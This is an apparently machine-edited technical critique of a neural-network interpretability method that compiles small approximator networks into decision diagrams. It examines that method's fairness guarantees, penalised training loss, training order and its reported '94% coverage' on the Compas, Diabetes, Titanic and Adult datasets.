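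Monotonicity means, for instance, that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. If a monotone approximator approves someone, the global model will also approve that person at any higher income. But the main network might approve another applicant at a middle income and refuse them at a high one, so the global model may not be monotone.

The whole model can be biased by gender even if the approximator is not. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich town. Suppose an approximator admits those with good grades who passed the exam, and the main network also admits those with good grades who are male or come from a rich town. The approximator ignores gender, so all its decisions are unbiased. However, the global model rejects a woman with good grades who failed the exam and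 doesn't come from a rich town, while it would admit a man with the same record. The approximator's guarantee doesn't cover her case because it never applies to rejections.

Brassart and Simon say that fairness would extend to the entire model if the approximators covered all positive cases. This is correct if "all positive cases" means every possible input that gets a yes, but then the main network adds nothing and could be removed. Covering all the positive cases in a dataset would not be enough.

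Equal approval rates are a different kind of fairness, and having them in the approximators does not guarantee them in the combined system either. If an approximator approves 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the main network then approves another 20 men and 5 women, the totals are 50 and 35. Even without a main network, ignoring gender does not ensure equal rates, because an approximator that uses only collateral will approve men more often if more of them have collateral. The approximators may also decide a larger share of cases for one group than for another, which *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) treats as a separate fairness problem.

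Prohibitions don't carry over to the main network, which may approve someone under 18 even if an approximator provably never does. Brassart and Simon suggest combining the compiled diagrams with known rules, such as legal requirements. To enforce a prohibition, the bank would have to apply the rule to the final output, approving an applicant only if the global model outputs 1 and the applicant is at least 18. The rule then holds for every decision, but some sufficient reasons become longer. For example, "collateral" would have to become "collateral and at least 18".

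Brassart and Simon's largest overstatement is that the majority of decisions "remain provably correct". They can only prove what an approximator computes, and no analysis of a network can establish whether an applicant will repay. The proofs about the digit network of Shi and colleagues held even for images that the network misclassified. If that network were an approximator, the global model would inherit its mistakes along with the proofs.

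They also say that their system "knows when it doesn't know", because it can flag the cases that no approximator has decided. The flag shows only that the main network made the decision, which may still be right, and an approximator's mistakes would go unflagged. The flag would also appear very often. In the earlier example of 100 loan applications, where a small network made 27 approvals, the bank would have to flag the other 73, including all 64 refusals.

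### Why refusals are not covered

The global model outputs 0 only if the main network and all the approximators output 0, so an approximator that outputs 0 leaves the decision to the other networks. Every refusal therefore depends on the main network, and a proof about refusals would require a proof about that network.

If the networks were joined by taking the minimum instead of the maximum, any approximator could settle a refusal, but every approval would depend on the main network. Designers can get the same effect by choosing which answer to represent as 1, which determines the safety claims they can prove. They can use an approximator to prove that a car always brakes when an obstacle is close if 1 means "brake", but not that the car never accelerates there if 1 means "accelerate".

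LaBRI's *Trustworthy AI*, a description of a 2023 research project led by Simon, proposed building two logical formulas that bound a neural network's decisions, Up for yes and Down for no. Brassart and Simon's published method handles only yes decisions.

### Why a wrong yes is final

Doctors face a similar problem when they combine several tests and treat a patient as ill if any test is positive, a rule known as "believe the positive". If the first test is positive, the second cannot change the result. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) show in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* that, compared with any one of the tests alone, the combination detects at least as large a share of ill people but correctly clears at most as large a share of healthy people.

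Broemeling (2011) notes in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* that the combined false-positive rate is at most the sum of the separate rates. In his example, which uses hypothetical data on lung cancer, CT and MRI scans have false-positive rates of about 29% and 38%. The rate rises to 58% under the "believe the positive" rule, which counts a patient as positive if either scan is positive, but the two scans together find 92% of the cancers, compared with 68% and 60% separately.

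The same limits apply to the global model. If three approximators and a main network each wrongly approve 10% of bad applicants, the global model wrongly approves between 10% and 40% of them. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 34%. Networks that learn from the same data probably share many of their mistakes, which would lower the figure.

If an approximator fails to approve a good applicant, the main network can still do so and only coverage suffers, but the main network cannot correct an approximator's approval of a bad applicant. Brassart and Simon therefore penalize false approvals more heavily when they train the approximators. When they trained the approximators before the main network, they still reported false-positive figures between 15% and 36% for the approximators, depending on the dataset and the number of approximators.

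### Which version of the network the proof covers

Like Shi and colleagues, Brassart and Simon train a network with a smooth curve, then compile a binarised version that uses thresholds in place of the curve. The two versions can give different outputs for the same input.

Suppose an approximator adds the outputs of two hidden neurons and approves a loan if the total is at least 1.5. For one applicant, the weighted sum in each neuron is 0.2 above its threshold. The smooth curve turns 0.2 into about 0.55, so the total is 1.10 and the smooth version rejects the application. In the binarised version, both neurons output 1, so the total is 2 and the application is approved. A property proved for the binarised version may therefore be false for the smooth one. The bank has to use the binarised version for its decisions, and should also measure accuracy on that version.

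Rounding can cause a further discrepancy. Computers round decimal numbers, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order of the terms. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such details of the computing environment and change their behavior in response. These networks fooled every verifier tested. Rounding could also affect an ordinary binarised network, one not designed to deceive, if a weighted sum is extremely close to a threshold. A bank could avoid this by using the decision diagram itself to make the covered decisions, because following a diagram takes only yes/no tests and no arithmetic.

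### A router instead of a maximum

To cover refusals as well, Brassart and Simon are investigating another use for an approximator's diagram. The diagram would no longer make the decision itself. An output of 1 would send the case to a specialized approximator, which could answer yes or no or choose among several classes. An output of 0 would send the case to the main network. If r is the router, s the specialized approximator and m the main network, then

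y(X) = s(X) if r(X) = 1, and y(X) = m(X) if r(X) = 0.

Brassart and Simon say that preliminary results suggest similar coverage, but they give no figures.

In the small neuron, for example, whenever A and B are equal, the output matches them, whatever C is. A router could therefore check whether A and B are equal and send those cases to a specialized approximator that returns A. Together they would cover four of the eight inputs, two approvals and two refusals. The main network would decide the other four, where A and B differ.

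For the cases it receives, the specialized approximator's answer is the global model's answer, so some prohibitions proved for the approximator also hold for the global model. In this example, the global model provably never approves anyone for whom A and B are both 0. But proofs about the global model must include the router. A sufficient reason must guarantee both that the case reaches the specialized approximator and that the approximator gives the stated answer. When A and B are both 1, A alone determines the specialized approximator's answer, but the reason for the global model's decision has to be "A and B", because a different value of B would send the case to the main network. If the router tests gender, changing an applicant's gender may also send the application to the main network, even if the specialized approximator doesn't use gender.

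The router also has a disadvantage. Taking the maximum of the networks' outputs lets the main network approve a good applicant whom the approximators missed. But once a router sends an applicant to a specialized approximator, the main network can't correct a wrong refusal or a wrong approval.

Compiling the router would let us prove which cases go to which network, but not that the small network handles its cases well. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) address that problem statistically in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. Their router uses only the features to choose between a simple model, such as a small decision tree, and a black box before either runs. They call a case safe if the simple model's error exceeds the black box's by no more than a chosen tolerance. They use a separate set of cases with known outcomes to adjust the router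 so that, with high confidence, the share of unsafe cases among those it sends to the simple model stays below a chosen limit.

A strict limit requires a lot of evidence. If the router sends 300 of these cases to the simple model and all of them are safe, we can be 90% confident that the unsafe share is below about 0.8%. In one experiment with a limit of 20%, about two thirds of all cases were safe, but the router sent only 24% of cases to the decision tree. The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the ones used to adjust the router. It applies to the group as a whole, so any individual decision could still be unsafe. Brassart and Simon could apply a similar check to a compiled router, which would add statistical evidence about accuracy to the exact proofs.

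### Networks or decision trees

The inequality behind the guarantee does not require the approximators to be neural networks. Brassart and Simon acknowledge that decision trees or small random forests could be used instead. These are easier to explain and sometimes have a more compact logical form. Training a tree also sets the cut-offs for features such as age, so designers don't have to divide those features into brackets beforehand.

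Brassart and Simon prefer networks to trees because networks are more flexible to train. The usual training method makes many small changes to a network's weights, and it can train the approximators and the main network together. Trees are hard to include in this process because they change in jumps. Brassart and Simon add that networks can be fine-tuned for specific tasks and are well suited to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. But a tree can also learn from another model's answers, so distillation is a weaker argument for networks than joint training.

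But in Brassart and Simon's experiments, joint training generally led to lower coverage and more false approvals than training the approximators first or training every part separately, and trees could probably be used with either of those methods. Random forests with 100 trees also scored at least as high as large neural networks on all four datasets, using a measure that combines precision and recall. A forest of that size is difficult to analyze, and they report no results for single trees or small forests as approximators. Their preference for networks therefore rests mainly on what they hope to do with them later.

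## Training the small networks to say yes only when sure

During training, Brassart and Simon penalize an approximator's wrong yes, which the main network can't correct, more heavily than a wrong no. They do this with the loss function, which gives each output a number that is higher for worse outputs. Training adjusts the approximator's weights to lower the average of these numbers.

### The penalty

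The loss for one example is

L = −(p(1 − y) log(1 − x) + y log x)

Here y is the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), x is the network's output, between 0 and 1, and p is the penalty. Only one of the two terms applies to each example. For an applicant who would repay, y is 1 and the loss is −log x, which is zero at x = 1 and grows as x falls. For an applicant who would default, y is 0 and the loss is −p log(1 − x). With p = 1 this is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes/no problems. With p = 5, an output of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the applicant would repay and 8.05 if the applicant would default.

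Brassart and Simon tried several loss functions and kept this one because it worked best. They do not work out how sure a network must be before it says yes, but the answer follows from the formula. Take a group of applicants who look identical to the network, and let q be the share who would repay. If the network gives them all the output x, the average loss is

−(p(1 − q) log(1 − x) + q log x).

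Its slope is p(1 − q)/(1 − x) − q/x. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so q(1 − x) = p(1 − q)x, and the best output is

x = q / (q + p(1 − q)).

With p = 1 the best output is simply q. With p = 5, a group in which 70% would repay should get an output of only 0.32. The network says yes when x is at least ½, which requires q ≥ p(1 − q), or

q ≥ p/(1 + p).

Good applicants in the group must outnumber bad ones by at least p to one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same threshold from the costs of the two errors. He also showed that multiplying the number of negative training examples, here by p, has the same effect.

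### Do trained networks follow the formula?

The formula describes a network that has minimized its loss, and real training may stop short of that or overshoot. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) derived an equivalent formula in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* and tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia with 50%, 90% or 99% of the weight on the positive class. As the weight increased, the outputs moved further from the true rates of pneumonia but stayed very close to the formula's predictions.

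Weighting can lose its effect in large networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports that weights matter early in training, but their effect then fades. For most ratios up to 256 to 1, the result eventually becomes indistinguishable from unweighted training. Once a network fits every training example perfectly, there is almost no loss left to weight. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found a similar fading on images, but weights did help simpler models when one class was rare. An approximator is small and usually can't fit every example, so the penalty should keep its effect.

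The formula is less reliable for trees. Elkan argued that changing the class balance has little effect on how standard methods grow a decision tree. In *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers*, Goto (2026) compared models trained with and without class weights to rank bank products for customers. The weights made the rankings worse, and the shift that theory predicts accounted for 98% of the damage in a neural network but only 23% in boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Goto's weights ran from 78 into the millions, so a penalty of 2 might cause less trouble. Still, this is a practical reason to prefer networks as approximators, though Brassart and Simon do not mention it.

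### Five penalties on the Diabetes data

Brassart and Simon tuned their method on Diabetes, a medical dataset with eight features, which become 29 yes/no features after binarisation. A yes here means diabetes. Each result is an average over 100 training runs, each with 500 passes through the data. The results with one approximator, next to the derived threshold, were:

| Penalty p | Lowest q for a yes | Recall on positives | Recall on negatives | Precision of a yes |
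|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Recall on negatives is the share of people without diabetes who get a no. Both recall columns change as the formula predicts, with fewer yeses as the penalty rises and almost none at 25.

Precision is a stricter test. If the network says yes only to groups in which q is at least 0.83, then at least 83% of its yeses should be right. Precision meets this minimum at p = 1 and p = 2, falls slightly short at p = 5, and drops sharply at p = 10, even though a more cautious network should be more precise.

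The collapse in precision at p = 10 probably comes from averaging across runs. The figures imply roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives, so a recall of 0.46 and a false-positive rate of 0.12 should give a precision of about 0.79, not 0.57. In a run where the network never outputs yes, precision is zero divided by zero, which software often records as zero. If this happened in 28% of the runs, the average would be 0.57. The other runs would then have had a recall of about 0.64, a false-positive rate of about 0.17 and a precision of 0.79, almost the same as at p = 5. On this reading, raising the penalty from 5 to 10 made about a quarter of the networks useless and left the rest almost unchanged.

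With three approximators the results were:

| Penalty p | Recall on positives | Recall on negatives | Precision of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

In this series, recall on positives should fall between p = 1 and p = 2, but it rises by a point. That may be chance, since there is no measure of how much the runs varied. More surprisingly, this system accepts people much more often than the one-approximator version at low penalties. If every network had learned the true probabilities, all of them would accept the same people, and adding more would change nothing. In practice, each network makes its own errors, and taking the maximum selects the highest estimate.

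The two tables may also measure different things. The row for three approximators at p = 2 is identical to the one Brassart and Simon later give for their complete method, so it seems to include the main network. The one-approximator rows seem instead to measure the approximator alone. In a later run at p = 1.2, the approximator found 69% of positives and the global model found 79%, and only 69% falls between the values in the neighbouring rows.

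If the whole three-approximator series includes the main network, the recall of 0.02 in the last row means that the main network also rejected almost all the positives, because the global model outputs yes whenever the main network does. The main network must have been trained with the same penalty, or have failed for some other reason. But the argument for a high penalty relies on the main network catching the positives that the approximators miss, and it can't do that if it rejects them too. It would make more sense to penalize only the approximators, which sequential and separate training allow.

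Brassart and Simon choose p = 2 as a good balance between precision and recall. By their own combined measure, the F1-score, p = 5 is better with one approximator (0.73 against 0.70) and equal with three (0.72). With three, p = 5 also reduces wrong yeses from 35% of negatives to 18%, but lowers recall by 17 points. A value of 2 is a weak standard for being sure, since an approximator may then say yes to a group in which one person in three should get a no. Because a wrong yes is final, there is a good case for p = 5.

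### Applying the penalty after training

A designer can also train the network without a penalty, then require more certainty before it says yes, as Elkan recommended for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on chest X-rays and everyday images, weighting one class 99 to 1 in most of the tests. Plain training followed by an adjustment gave a lower average weighted loss in all seven comparisons, even though the other networks had trained on that loss. For pneumonia the difference was 7%. The final yes/no decisions improved less, and in two cases not at all.

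Their explanation is that heavy weights leave the network with less to gain from learning. With p = 25, the best output is 0.004 for a group with q = 0.1 and 0.085 for one with q = 0.7. Both are a clear no, so the network gains little by telling the groups apart. If half of all cases are positive, it can do fairly well by giving every case an output of 0.04, and some of the failed Diabetes runs may have stopped close to doing this.

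To match p = 5 with a plainly trained approximator, the designer would accept only outputs of at least 0.83. The smooth curve reaches 0.83 when the output neuron's weighted sum is about 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, so the designer can subtract 1.61 from that sum and keep the usual threshold of zero. The result is still a binarised network of the same size. The designer should choose the exact cut-off after binarising the hidden neurons, because that step changes the sums.

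Brassart and Simon report no such test, and the penalty might still work better for very small networks. Autor and colleagues note that weighting increases the reward for learning at extreme probabilities. A network too small to learn everything may do better by concentrating on the groups where a yes is nearly certain.

Either way, the designer has to pick a penalty or a cut-off without knowing how many wrong yeses it will produce. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020), in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*, set the limit on errors directly and look for the largest region of yeses that keeps errors within it. In one of their examples, a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability that the correct answer is yes equals the feature. If wrong yeses may make up at most 2% of all cases, the largest region is everything above 0.8. A penalty of 4 would give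 the same region here, but in another population it could allow far more or far fewer errors.

### Training order and the path through the maximum

Brassart and Simon describe three ways to train the networks. In sequential training, the approximators learn first and the main network learns afterwards, so that it can focus on the cases they don't handle. In simultaneous training, all the networks learn together. In separate training, each network learns on its own and the designer joins them at the end.

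In the first two orders, the loss depends on the largest output, which raises the question of which networks should learn from each example. Training uses gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Suppose the approximators give a patient with diabetes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the main network gives 0.4. The global output is 0.4, and a small change to any other output would not affect it, so under the MAX rule only the main network learns from this patient. Standard software works the same way, and PyTorch's *torch.amax* splits the gradient evenly when several values tie, according to its documentation. Under the ALL rule, every network receives the gradient, and training pushes all four outputs up.

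MAX is the correct calculation, but it can leave a network with nothing to learn from. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) describes training through a maximum as generally unstable and sensitive to the starting weights. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a related problem in systems that pass some cases to outside experts. When training rewards only the highest-scoring of the experts who are right, a small early lead can become permanent. Training in those systems lowers the losing experts' scores, whereas MAX ignores the losing networks, so the effect should be milder here. ALL avoids the problem but doesn't encourage the networks to specialize.

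The Diabetes comparison used three approximators and p = 2:

| Training | Recall, global model | Recall, approximators | Relative coverage | Recall, main network | Approximators' false-positive figure | Accuracy, global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, ALL | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Sequential, MAX | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Simultaneous, ALL | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
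| Simultaneous, MAX | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Relative coverage is the approximators' recall divided by the global model's recall. Separate training is not included because it passes no gradient through the maximum.

The 0.56 for simultaneous training with MAX may be the share of the approximators' yeses that are wrong. It can't be a false-positive rate in the usual sense, because the approximators can't wrongly accept more negatives than the global model does. With a recall of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.71, the global model wrongly accepts about 28% of negatives.

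Under ALL, the two orders differ mainly in the approximators' wrong yeses, 27% against 34%, and Brassart and Simon continue with sequential training. The table also shows how little the networks divide the task of finding positives. In sequential training with ALL, the main network finds 63% of positives, but the approximators had already found 54 of those 63 points, so it adds only 9. Simultaneous training with MAX comes closest to a real division, with an overlap of only 4 points, but there the main network finds most of the detected positives.

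Training the networks in a different order might work better. In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) studied image and text networks with small classifiers attached partway through, so that easy inputs can be classified without running the whole network. For one image network, adding the classifiers after training gave 10% accuracy at a quarter of the full computing budget and 72% at the full budget. Training everything together from the start gave 36% and 68%. Training the large network first and then everything together gave 36% and 71%. The gain might be smaller for approximators because, unlike these classifiers, they don't share layers with the large network.

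### Full coverage from a useless main network

Sequential training with MAX has a relative coverage of 1.00, but only because the main network finds no positives, so every correct yes comes from an approximator.

The likely cause is that the main network starts learning after the approximators have already identified the easy positives. Among 1,000 patients, half of them with diabetes, the approximators miss 170 of those with the disease and correctly say no to 370 of those without it. So only 31% of the patients they say no to have diabetes, while p = 2 requires 67% for a yes. Unless the main network quickly finds a subgroup with a much higher rate, its best output is about 0.19 for everyone. Once its output for a patient falls below an approximator's, MAX passes it no gradient for that patient.

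| Per 1,000 patients, 500 with diabetes | Sequential, ALL | Sequential, MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the approximators | 360 | 330 |
| Found by the global model | 405 | 330 |
| Relative coverage | 89% | 100% |
| Wrong yeses, global model | 175 | 130 |
| Correct decisions | 730 | 700 |

Relative coverage is 11 points higher with MAX, but the approximators find 30 fewer patients and the global model finds 75 fewer. Accuracy falls by only three points because the global model also produces fewer false positives.

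A designer could reach 100% more easily by training with ALL and then deleting the main network. The approximators would still find 360 patients, with about 135 wrong yeses, and would make about 725 correct decisions. The main network adds 45 correct yeses and about 40 wrong ones, so it barely improves accuracy on this dataset.

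## Results on four datasets and what the 94% figure counts

After tuning their method on Diabetes, Brassart and Simon ran it on Compas, Titanic and Adult. They conclude that the method can "formally analyze over 94% of decisions in standard benchmarks without sacrificing accuracy." The 94% is the best of the four results, counts only correct yes answers, and comes from different settings than the accuracy figures.

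### The four datasets

Each dataset is a table of facts about people, with one yes/no question to answer about each person.

| Dataset | Question | Original features | Yes/no features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Will this defendant reoffend? | 13 | 18 |
| Diabetes | Does this patient have diabetes? | 8 | 29 |
| Titanic | Did this passenger survive? | 7 | 16 |
| Adult | Does this person earn over $50,000 a year? | 14 | 113 |

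Adult has by far the most features once they are in yes/no form. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and many of its 14 features are categories. Binarising a category usually means making one yes/no feature for each possible value. Native country has 41 values and education has 16, so the total can easily exceed a hundred.

As in the tuning experiments, each result is an average over 100 training runs, with no measure of how much the runs varied. Brassart and Simon also don't report how many people were in the test sets.

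### Is there a loss of accuracy?

The main measure of accuracy is the F1-score. For each answer, yes or no, it is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the precision and R the recall, so it is high only if both are high. On Adult, the method's yes answers have a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.90, which gives an F1-score of 0.81. Its no answers have a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.66, which gives 0.75. The average of the two F1-scores is 0.78, which matches the published score, so the published scores appear to be averages over both answers.

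| Dataset | New method | Neural network | Random forest | Neural network, as quoted in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Titanic | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Adult | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The new method scores the same as the neural network on Compas and one to three points lower on the other three datasets. In their results section, Brassart and Simon call the scores "close", which is fair. The phrase "without sacrificing accuracy" is too strong, though a one-point difference could be due to chance.

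The gap is larger if we use the scores in the last column, which Brassart and Simon give when they introduce the datasets. The new method is then behind on all four, by as much as eight points on Titanic. They don't explain why they give two scores for a neural network on the same dataset. Binarisation may be part of the reason. They acknowledge that the large network performs worse when trained on yes/no features, and they are working on this. The loss may be avoidable, because only the approximators need yes/no features, and the main network could use exact ages and incomes.

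The F1-scores also don't show how the type of error changes. On Adult, the new method correctly identifies 90% of the high earners, compared with 83% for the neural network. But it also wrongly classifies 34% of the people who earn less as high earners, compared with 22% for the neural network and 19% for the random forest. Taking the maximum of the four networks' outputs makes these false positives more likely, because a positive output from any one network is enough. This works against the penalty of 2 that Brassart and Simon placed on false positives during training.

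### What relative coverage divides

The 94% is a relative coverage, the approximators' recall divided by the global model's. Brassart and Simon call these two recalls approximator coverage and model coverage, and define them as accuracy on positive cases. Their results show that this accuracy is recall rather than precision. For Diabetes with three approximators and p = 2, model coverage is 0.81, which matches the recall on positives in the detailed results for the same settings, while the precision is 0.71.

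With one approximator, relative coverage for Adult is 0.83/0.88 = 0.94, the 94% that Brassart and Simon give as their best case. Their worst case is Compas, where relative coverage is 0.47/0.62, which they report as 75%.

Both recalls include only people for whom yes is the right answer, so relative coverage excludes every no and every wrong yes. An approximator that output yes for everyone would have a relative coverage of 100%.

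Brassart and Simon's verbal description of relative coverage differs slightly from the ratio they publish. They describe it as the share of the global model's positive predictions that the approximator also makes, which would include false positives. Recalculating it this way from their published rates gives about 95% for Adult, 91% for Diabetes, 80% for Compas and 78% for Titanic, compared with published ratios of 94%, 87%, 75% and 80%. The choice of definition therefore makes only a small difference here.

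Whether the 94% is a share of positive predictions or of all decisions matters much more. Brassart and Simon correctly describe it as a share of positive predictions in their results section, but as a share of "decisions" in the abstract and conclusion. They also put the unverifiable decisions at 6% to 25%, but those percentages leave out the refusals, none of which the method can verify.

### Coverage and accuracy come from different runs

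The 94% and 75% figures come from systems with one approximator and a penalty of 1.2, while the F1-scores come from systems with three approximators and a penalty of 2. Readers therefore can't tell the F1-score of the Adult system with 94% coverage, or the coverage of the system with an F1-score of 0.78.

Diabetes is the exception, because the tuning experiments included the settings used in the F1 comparison. With three approximators and p = 2, its relative coverage is 0.89 and its F1-score is 0.72. At p = 1.2, relative coverage rises to 0.97. Approximators output yes more readily when the penalty is lower, so the other datasets may also have had lower coverage in the runs that produced their F1-scores.

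Brassart and Simon did not choose the most flattering coverage figures, however. With three approximators, coverage was higher on every dataset. The results for sequential training were:

| Dataset | Approximators | Recall, approximators | Recall, global model | Relative coverage | "Misclassified zeros" | Precision, global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
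| Adult | 3 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Compas | 1 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Compas | 3 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Titanic | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Titanic | 3 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Diabetes | 3 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

"Misclassified zeros" appears to be the approximators' false-positive rate.

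Going from one approximator to three raises relative coverage by 3 points on Adult, 10 on Diabetes, 12 on Compas and 15 on Titanic. The global model's precision stays the same on Adult and falls by one to three points on the other datasets. The approximators produce noticeably more false positives on Compas and Titanic, but fewer on Diabetes, where they also find more of the positive cases. Because the approximators' outputs are combined by taking the maximum, adding a network can never remove a positive prediction. The three approximators on Diabetes must therefore have learned something different from what the single one learned.

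Brassart and Simon say that sequential training gives slightly better coverage than training every network separately, which is true on all four datasets with one approximator. With three, sequential training gives higher coverage on Titanic, equal coverage on Compas, and lower coverage on Adult and Diabetes, where separate training reaches 0.99 and 0.98. On Diabetes, separately trained approximators give a positive answer for 38% of the people without the disease, compared with 26% after sequential training.

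### How much does the main network add?

If "misclassified zeros" is the false-positive rate, we can work out how accurate three approximators would be without a main network. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy is the average of recall on positives and recall on negatives. For Adult, that is the average of 0.88 and 0.72, or 80%. The table compares these accuracies with those of the large neural network from the F1 comparison. We calculated both columns from Brassart and Simon's rates; they report neither.

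| Dataset | Three approximators alone | Large neural network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% | 80.5% |
| Compas | 62.5% | 66% |
| Titanic | 75.5% | 80% |
| Diabetes | 76.5% | 73.5% |

On Adult and Diabetes, the small networks seem to do about as well as the large one, so a designer could again delete the main network with little loss of accuracy. If all three approximators then returned no, that decision would be final, and compiling them would allow every refusal to be formally verified, as well as every approval. The large network is three to five points more accurate on Compas and Titanic, so there is a clearer reason to combine it with approximators there.

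Adult also has the highest relative coverage. This may be because small networks can handle almost the entire task, in which case the 94% is weak evidence that the method can separate easy cases from hard ones.

### A thousand people from Adult

To count the covered decisions, we need to know how many people in the test set were positives. Brassart and Simon don't say, but the published rates reveal it. If s is the share of positives, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

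precision = rs / (rs + f(1 − s)).

For the new method on Adult, r is 0.90 and f is 0.34. With s = 0.5, the formula gives a precision of 0.73, which is the published value. With s = 0.24, roughly the share of high earners in the full dataset, the precision would be 0.46. Solving for s gives about 0.51 on each of the other three datasets. The test sets must have contained about as many positives as negatives, probably because Brassart and Simon removed some records from the larger group.

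Among 1,000 people from such a test set, 500 earn over $50,000. With one approximator, the published rates would give the following counts.

| | Earns over $50,000 | Earns less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes from the approximator | 415 | 130 | 545 |
| Yes from the main network only | 25 | 1 | 26 |
| No | 60 | 369 | 429 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The approximator finds 415 of the 440 high earners that the global model finds, which gives the 94% figure. It also gives 130 wrong yeses, so it makes 545 decisions in all, or about 55% of the total. The other 455 depend on the main network, and 429 of them are refusals.

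The same calculation gives about 51% of all decisions for Diabetes and 38% each for Compas and Titanic. With three approximators, the figures rise to 58% for Adult, 53% for Diabetes, and 49% each for Compas and Titanic. These shares vary much less than the relative coverages, partly because wrong yeses also count as covered decisions.

About 76% of the approximator's decisions on Adult are right (415 of 545). Coverage is easier to judge alongside accuracy. *Bern2Edge* (2026), for example, reports both for a system that turns a neural network into readable rules and leaves the remaining cases to a decision tree. Its compact rule sets cover 77.6% to 89.5% of all test samples and are right on 85.9% to 87.2% of those. Settings that allow more rules raise coverage to between 89.9% and 95.8%, but accuracy on the covered samples falls to between 84.5% and 86.3%. These figures come from a different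 task, so they don't show which method is better.

### The same approximator in the full population

High earners make up half of the balanced test set but only 23.93% of the original records, according to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. If the removed records were chosen at random, the approximator should have the same recall and false-positive rate in the full population. We can then redo the count for 1,000 people, 240 of whom earn over $50,000.

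| Recalculated | Earns over $50,000 | Earns less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes from the approximator | 199 | 198 | 397 |
| Yes from the main network only | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| No | 29 | 560 | 589 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The approximator now makes about 40% of all decisions, and half of them are wrong. Relative coverage is still 94%, because it depends only on recall, which doesn't change with the number of negatives.

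The effect is smaller on the datasets that are already more balanced. *An Effective Methodology for Diabetes Prediction in the Case of Class Imbalance* reports that the Diabetes data covers 768 women from Arizona, 268 of whom (35%) have the disease. At that share, 46% of the single approximator's yes answers would be wrong, compared with 32% in a balanced test. For Compas, *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) reports that 2,483 of 5,278 people (47%) reoffended, so balancing changes very little.

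Balancing also weakens the penalty. With p = 1.2, an approximator should output yes for a group only if it contains at least 1.2 positives for each negative. If Brassart and Simon balanced the Adult training data as well, they kept only about one in three of the lower earners. A group with 1.2 high earners for each lower earner in the balanced data has 1.2 for every 3.2 in the full population, so an approximator could output yes for people with only a 27% chance of earning over $50,000. Requiring a chance of at least one half would take a penalty of about 3.2 on the balanced data.

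The new method also falls further behind in accuracy on the full Adult population. At the settings used for the F1-scores, it would be right for about 72% of that population, the neural network for 79% and the random forest for 81%. In the balanced test, the figures are 78%, 80.5% and 82%, so a gap of a few points becomes seven to ten. Answering no every time would do better than the new method, since *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) reports that a constant answer is right for 75.4% of its Adult test set. The University of Toronto lists an error rate of 19.54%, or about 80.5% accuracy, for 1R, a rule that uses only one feature.

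1R learned from data with the natural share of high earners, so it had an advantage in that comparison. Balanced tests are a reasonable way to study a method because they stop a model from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. To use an Adult approximator in practice, a designer would raise the penalty or the cut-off for a yes. That would reduce the wrong yeses, but the approximator would also find fewer high earners, and Brassart and Simon's results do not show what coverage would remain.

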